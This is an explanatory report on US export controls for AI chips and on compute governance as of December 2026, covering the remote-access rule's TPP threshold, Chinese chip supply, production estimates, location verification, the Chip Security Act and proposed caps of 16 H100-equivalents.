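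The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million TPP, for one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres that already supply more have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

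| Chip | Number with a combined TPP of 12 million | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 5,068 | 20,300 |
| Nvidia H200 | 758 | 3,600 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 86 | 1,650 |

The limit is strict for training. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H200s would take about 13 months to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. The limit restricts inference less, because a company can serve its users from several unlinked data centres, each below the limit, but cannot easily train one model that way. The total also excludes memory, so at the same TPP a data centre with H20s would have more than five times the bandwidth of one with H200s. The H20s may not count towards the limit, because the rule covers the Bureau's main category of advanced chips, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside that category.

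The same rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. US-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

### Chinese chips and their supply

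The best Chinese chips are closer to American ones in specifications than in supply. Huawei's 910C has about three quarters of the H200's 16-bit speed and two thirds of its memory bandwidth. The 950DT, the version of Huawei's 950 series for decode and training, raises bandwidth to 4 terabytes per second but has a lower TPP, about 8,000. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has a TPP of roughly 4,100, though that figure relies on an uncertain 8-bit rating. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a December 2025 analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, projected that no Huawei chip would match the H200 before the end of 2027. Huawei has since brought its plans forward.

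Real performance is harder to compare. Blablová and Rahman cite a test by DeepSeek in which the 910C reached 60% of the H100's performance. They take this to mean 60% of the H100's peak, and conclude that the 910C achieved about 80% of its own peak. If DeepSeek instead meant 60% of the 700–750 TFLOPS that an H100 reaches in large matrix multiplications, the 910C achieved less than 60% of its peak. They also describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, and report that developers used Western hardware to train over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Since then, Huawei has trained Pangu Ultra MoE on its Ascend chips, which shows that Chinese chips can train large models.

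Manufacturing is the greater constraint. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Blablová and Rahman report that at SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, fewer than half of the chips work, compared with about 90% at TSMC using a similar process. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 chips of the 910 series in 2025. These numbers may overstate what China can make itself, because TSMC unknowingly produced an estimated 2 million or more 910B processors for companies acting for Huawei.

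*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, based on the number of chips multiplied by their performance. Huawei can't meet demand in China, and according to Shilov it has shelved its plan to sell the chips worldwide.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, shows the result at a single site. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that Horinger has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Electricity doesn't appear to be the limit, because Horinger has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment. By Nvidia's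 figures, that would be enough for more than 110,000 Rubins, which together have the 16-bit speed of about 450,000 H100s. One site can't establish the national gap, but the estimate is consistent with those of Huawei's output.

### What H200s would add

IFP calculated that a Chinese developer using H200s would pay about 50% more to match an American cluster of B300s for training in 8-bit arithmetic. An H200 delivers 70% of the B300's 8-bit speed per dollar and similar memory bandwidth per dollar. For inference, the H200 cluster would cost one to five times as much, depending on the job. Nvidia advertised a 30-fold advantage for Blackwell, but IFP points out that this figure compares speed per GPU rather than per dollar, uses 4-bit models only on Blackwell, and is based on a job that suits large scale-up groups.

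The inference range looks reasonable for a model such as Kimi K2.6. At 50 tokens per second for each user, the calculation above shows a GB300 in a rack of 72 producing about 4.6 times as much output as an H200 in a group of eight. The GB300 costs about 1.7 times as much, so it produces about 2.7 times as much output per dollar. For models too large for one server of H200s, such as Kimi K3, the gap could be well above fivefold.

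The 50% figure for training is out of date because the B300 is no longer the best American chip. Based on SemiAnalysis' cost figures, Rubin offers 2.2 times the GB300's 8-bit speed per dollar, but only about 1.3 times its measured training performance per dollar in the best MLPerf result. An H200 cluster would therefore cost roughly two to three times as much as an equivalent Rubin cluster. If American developers also learn to train mainly in 4-bit arithmetic, IFP estimates that the H200 would deliver only a fifth as much per dollar as the B300.

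### The case for the controls

Supporters argue that the United States' largest lead over China in AI is in computing power, and that selling chips would give up that lead. IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted H200 sales would have reduced this to between 6.7 and about 1.2 times. A larger supply lets American companies train bigger models, run more experiments and serve more users. The Bureau says its concern is military use, including cyberattacks and weapons development.

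The usual objection is that export controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless. IFP replies that China subsidises its chipmakers whatever the United States does, and that China cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so American sales would add to its supply rather than replace domestic chips. Events in 2026 support the first point. When Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing held back imports to protect its own industry, although Chinese companies were short of chips. These events also count against IFP's forecast that China would buy large numbers of chips, and IFP's scenarios for unrestricted sales now look too pessimistic about the American lead.

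IFP also warned that making H200s for China would take memory and packaging capacity from newer chips. If there really are 600,000 H200s in storage, they hold enough HBM, by capacity, for about 290,000 GB300s. Making H200s uses up memory and packaging capacity even when China doesn't use the chips.

### The case against

Opponents of the controls argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia's GPUs write software for CUDA, and the revenue from sales pays for research. According to a statement quoted by ArentFox Schiff, controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50%, from about 90% before the controls. Nvidia also warned that the H20 restrictions would cost it $5.5 billion.

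Supporters answer that Chinese companies already want Nvidia's chips and use domestic ones mainly because they have to. This argument is less convincing than it was in 2025. Huawei's engineers help large customers move their code from CUDA, and teams that train models on Ascend chips have raised the chips' utilisation considerably. Each project makes the next one easier. But China's import limits would encourage this work even if the United States lifted every restriction, so selling more chips might do little to slow it.

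Another criticism is that restricted chips get past the controls. Blablová and Rahman estimate that tens of thousands of high-performance GPUs were smuggled in 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s came up for resale after the November 2026 rule, and that a vendor in Shenzhen described selling to Russian and Iranian buyers as well. If the reports are right, sellers whom the Bureau would not have approved already had restricted chips.

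Leakage on this scale weakens the controls but does not defeat them. Five thousand B300s equal about 12,500 H100s in peak 8-bit speed, which is small compared with the millions of H100-equivalents sold each year. Renting chips abroad was probably a much larger gap, because it was legal and involved whole data centres. The November rule now restricts it, but enforcement will depend on whether the Bureau can learn where chips are and who uses them, for example through location checks.

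## Counting and limiting chips of many kinds

Officials can't enforce a limit on chips without knowing how many exist, where they are and who uses them. Governments and researchers have proposed registries, identity checks by cloud companies, electronic location checks and caps on the size of clusters. The information required for these measures is easier to get for some kinds of chip than others, largely because of how companies buy and sell the chips.

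### Sales reports and registries

If chipmakers had to report their sales, officials would learn the model and number of chips in each sale and the name of the buyer. A registry would also track each chip after its first sale. It would require a serial number for every chip and a new entry whenever a chip changes owner, moves or goes out of use.

Sales reports would cover most of the chips Nvidia and AMD make, because both sell to many outside buyers. But the buyer isn't always the user. Epoch AI believes that companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most servers with Nvidia GPUs, so Nvidia's own records may show only which server maker received the chips.

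Google and Amazon keep most of their chips, TPUs and Trainium respectively, to use or rent out. A reporting rule that applied only to sales would miss nearly all Trainium chips. Broadcom delivers TPUs to Google, so until 2026 the rule would have listed Google as their only buyer. Google now also sells TPUs, for example to Anthropic, so the rule could produce different records for identical chips. A registry that began when finished chips left the packaging plant would record them all the same way.

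A list of owners still wouldn't show which developers use the chips. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use for training and inference.

### How many chips each company has made

Without a registry, outsiders have to estimate production, and the evidence differs for each maker. The table summarises Epoch AI's methods.

| Maker | Main evidence | Main uncertainty |
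|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarterly revenue, divided by estimated prices | Prices, and how revenue divides between models |
| AMD | Revenue, divided by estimated prices | The same |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, divided by estimated TPU prices | How many of each TPU version Google bought |
| Amazon | One company statement, plus evidence from data centres | Trainium3 and the oldest chips |
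| Huawei | Estimates by outside analysts | The analysts disagree severalfold |
| Cambricon | Total unit sales in its annual report | How sales divide between products |

Nvidia's own statements provide a check on the method. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s by October 2025, and Nvidia disclosed 4 million.

Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more steps. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025, roughly 65% of it from custom processors and the rest from networking. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to TPUs. At its estimated prices, that would buy 1 million TPU v7s or 2.9 million of the smaller v6es. The total therefore depends heavily on the mix of versions, which Epoch AI estimates mainly from conversations with experts and analysts.

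Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its Trainium estimates as the least certain. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was too high, at about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

The evidence came largely from two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that they held about a million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. To estimate the total, it assumed that these sites had 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s. Even if the count at the two sites were exact, the total could be from 1.4 to 2.5 million under these assumptions.

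Amazon's statement removes most of the doubt about Trainium2, although "landed" could mean delivered or running. The statement doesn't cover Trainium3, which Epoch AI left out of its totals in February 2026 for lack of evidence. Estimates of how many of Amazon's older chips were delivered in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million, but these chips are slow enough that the difference matters little.

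The figures for Huawei vary even more. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips and the research firm Bernstein projected 700,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, but it may have counted only chips made entirely in China. A US regulator could resolve the uncertainty about Trainium by asking Amazon, but would need China's cooperation to do the same for Huawei.

### Where the chips are

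Customs records help because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so even chips that Google or Amazon never sell must cross a border to reach data centres elsewhere. Epoch AI combined these records with estimates of China's own production and found that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

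何 also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Since those chips provide 10% of the computing power, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. China's share of memory bandwidth is probably above 10%, because the H20s that Nvidia sold there have slow arithmetic but fast memory.

These shares count chips by location, but Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. Customs records cover a shrinking part of China's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia within the past year as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

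### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies can check who rents their chips. They need to know who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing power it uses, because the 12 million TPP limit in the US remote-access rule of November 2026 applies only to customers with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries.

Checking a customer's identity takes the same work whichever chip the customer rents. But Google and Amazon run the clouds that rent out most TPUs and Trainiums, so those two companies have most of the records of who rents these chips. Nvidia GPUs are available from many cloud companies, including small ones with less experience with identity checks.

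Measuring computing power requires knowing the chip's peak speed in each number format. For Google's TPU 8t, the published 4-bit rate implies that 238 chips reach 12 million TPP. If the chip is just as fast at 8 bits, a rate Google hasn't published, 119 chips are enough. Google can work out the correct chip count, but an outside inspector would have to ask for it.

Customer checks don't cover developers that use their own chips. When Google trains Gemini on its TPUs, there is no customer to check. A government that wanted to know about such training would need reports from the developer or a registry of the chips.

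### Location verification

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message from a server at a known location. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Replies to several servers narrow down the chip's location.

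Location checks require a protected key in each chip, software that can answer quickly and a network connection. They do not require knowing the chip's speed, so they avoid the problem of choosing a unit to measure it.

The public evidence that chip tracking works mostly concerns Nvidia. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that its developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in one US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not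 confirm his account.

Foster's account has since become more plausible, because Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). None of this shows that TPUs, Trainiums or AMD's GPUs can already respond to location checks.

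Electronic checks are optional under Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allows periodic audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from a US company that keeps continuous control of its chips. Certificates would suit Google and Amazon, which run most of their chips in their own data centres. Electronic checks would be more useful for GPUs that belong to many small owners. Audits are practical for Cerebras, because each of its large machines contains only one chip.

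*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a later version of the bill, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and covers chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them. Since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, the resulting records would not be enough to enforce a worldwide cap.

### US legislation in December 2026

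As of 8 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was part of the annual defence bill but not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in March, according to *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported plans to add it to the Senate's defence bill with two other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Faisal writes that the last approval needed from a lawmaker came on 3 December.

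Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December and that the House could vote within days. The bill contains all three measures. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

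The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, said the legislation would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines.

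A ban on Blackwell-class chips needs a measure that also works for other chip designs. The TPU v7 has a TPP of about 36,900, slightly above the B200's 36,000, so a limit at the B200's level would cover both. Trainium3 would fall well below that limit, despite its strong results with AI agents.

### A cap of 16 H100-equivalents

Some proposals would limit how much computing power anyone may connect without supervision. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement that would set this limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities.

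To apply such a limit, inspectors need to know how many chips there are, what type each one is and which ones are connected. They also need a conversion rate for every type. The table shows how many whole chips would fit under the limit using each of four units.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H20 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 13 |
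| Nvidia GB300 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Google TPU v7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 23 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 16 |

The gap is largest for the H20. A group of 106 H20s would have no more arithmetic speed than 16 H100s, but it could serve far more users because it would have about eight times their memory and memory bandwidth.

A GB300's H100-equivalent count depends heavily on the measure. Six GB300s count as 15 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, and their combined memory bandwidth is slightly less than that of 16 H100s. By Epoch AI's inference index, a GB300 equals about 25 H100s, so the six would count as about 150.

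That figure is too high for a cluster this small, because the 25-to-1 ratio applies to GB300s in groups of 72, which the cap would not allow without monitoring. The closely related B300, in groups of eight, has about half as much capacity on the index. At that rate, six chips would be worth about 80 H100s, still five times the limit.

The earlier calculation for Kimi K2.6, with 100,000-token conversations, gives a similar result. If each user gets 50 tokens per second, six GB300s could produce at most about 6,600 tokens per second in total. Sixteen H100s in two servers of eight could produce about 1,000, because each server has to hold and read its own copy of the weights. The GB300s could therefore produce six times as much as the H100s at this speed, and three times as much at 45 tokens per second per user.

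Adding a second limit on memory bandwidth, as the United States did in its January 2026 export rule, would reduce the number of H20s allowed from 106 to 13. It would still allow six GB300s, whose advantage comes from fitting a large model into one group. The limit would also need an exception for SRAM, because a single Groq 3 LPU has almost three times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s but holds only half a gigabyte, too little for any large model.

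For training, these differences hardly matter at such a low limit. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 50 years of 16-bit training to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Even if a poor conversion rate allowed three times as much computing power, training would still take more than 16 years. A cap in H100-equivalents can therefore prevent large training runs without an exact conversion rate, but it can't set a definite limit on how many AI agents an unmonitored cluster runs.

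### Separating training from inference

Most AI chips can both train models and serve them, though a few designs, such as OpenAI's Jalapeno, cannot. This would make it hard for a government to restrict training by classifying chips while leaving companies free to serve existing models.

Suppose a rule separated training chips from inference chips by their ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. A threshold between Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, and its inference chip, the TPU 8i, would classify Trainium3 and the H20 as inference chips, although developers can train models on both.

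Reinforcement learning further weakens the separation, because developers can generate a model's attempts at tasks on inference chips. Even the Taalas chip, which can run only one model, could generate text for training another model. A rule that exempted inference chips would therefore leave a large part of modern training unrestricted.

Rules could also limit the speed of links between chips, because a large initial training run needs fast connections among thousands of chips, while a company can serve users from many separate groups of chips. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s despite their slower links. A limit would have to be much stricter to prevent training, and it would then also slow inference on the largest models.

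Limiting the total arithmetic speed of connected chips seems more practical than sorting chips into two kinds. It restricts training most, because training depends mainly on arithmetic, and leaves more room for chips with fast memory. The 106 H20s in the table are a loophole if the aim is to limit AI agents, but not if it is to allow inference while preventing large training runs.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

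Most AI chips depend on the same few suppliers, so a government could count or restrict their components instead of the finished chips. Epoch AI tracks three: wafers from TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre processes, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which joins the memory to processors. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium all use them. Counting or restricting these components would cover chips that designers keep for their own use as well as chips they sell.

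These components are scarce. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power, and that new factories take years to build. The shortage gives the United States more leverage over who gets chips. It also makes large-scale secret production harder, because every wafer and memory stack already has a buyer.

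Component supply also provides a check on estimates of chip sales. An estimate is too high if it implies more HBM than manufacturers made. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests also using component supply to test whether H200 exports to China meet a condition of their licences, that they not take production capacity from US customers.

But component counts are a better measure of the number of chips than of their computing power. A million gigabytes of HBM is enough for about 3,500 GB300s or as many Rubins, since each chip has 288 gigabytes. Measured by 8-bit speed, the GB300s would equal 8,800 H100s and the Rubins 31,000. An agreement that capped HBM would have to lower the cap as designers got more arithmetic out of each gigabyte.

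Controls on HBM, and on the packaging that attaches it, also miss designs that don't use it, such as Groq's LPUs and Cerebras' wafer-sized chips. These chips still need advanced fabrication, so controls on factories would cover more designs. But factories use the same processes to make phone and computer processors, so officials counting wafers would greatly overstate the number of AI chips unless they knew what each wafer was for.

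US rules already deal with part of this problem. If a designer lacks approval, factories and packaging companies must presume that its advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that they have fewer ways to do so under the November 2026 rule. The presumption applies whether the designer calls its product a GPU, a TPU or something new.

TSMC's records don't cover most of Huawei's supply, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes its processors. The common point of control is one step earlier, in the machines that factories use to make chips. The MATCH Act would push US allies to restrict sales of machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and Faisal says it would give those allies 150 days to align their rules. Such controls can limit how many new chips China makes, whatever their design, but they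 can't show how many it already has.
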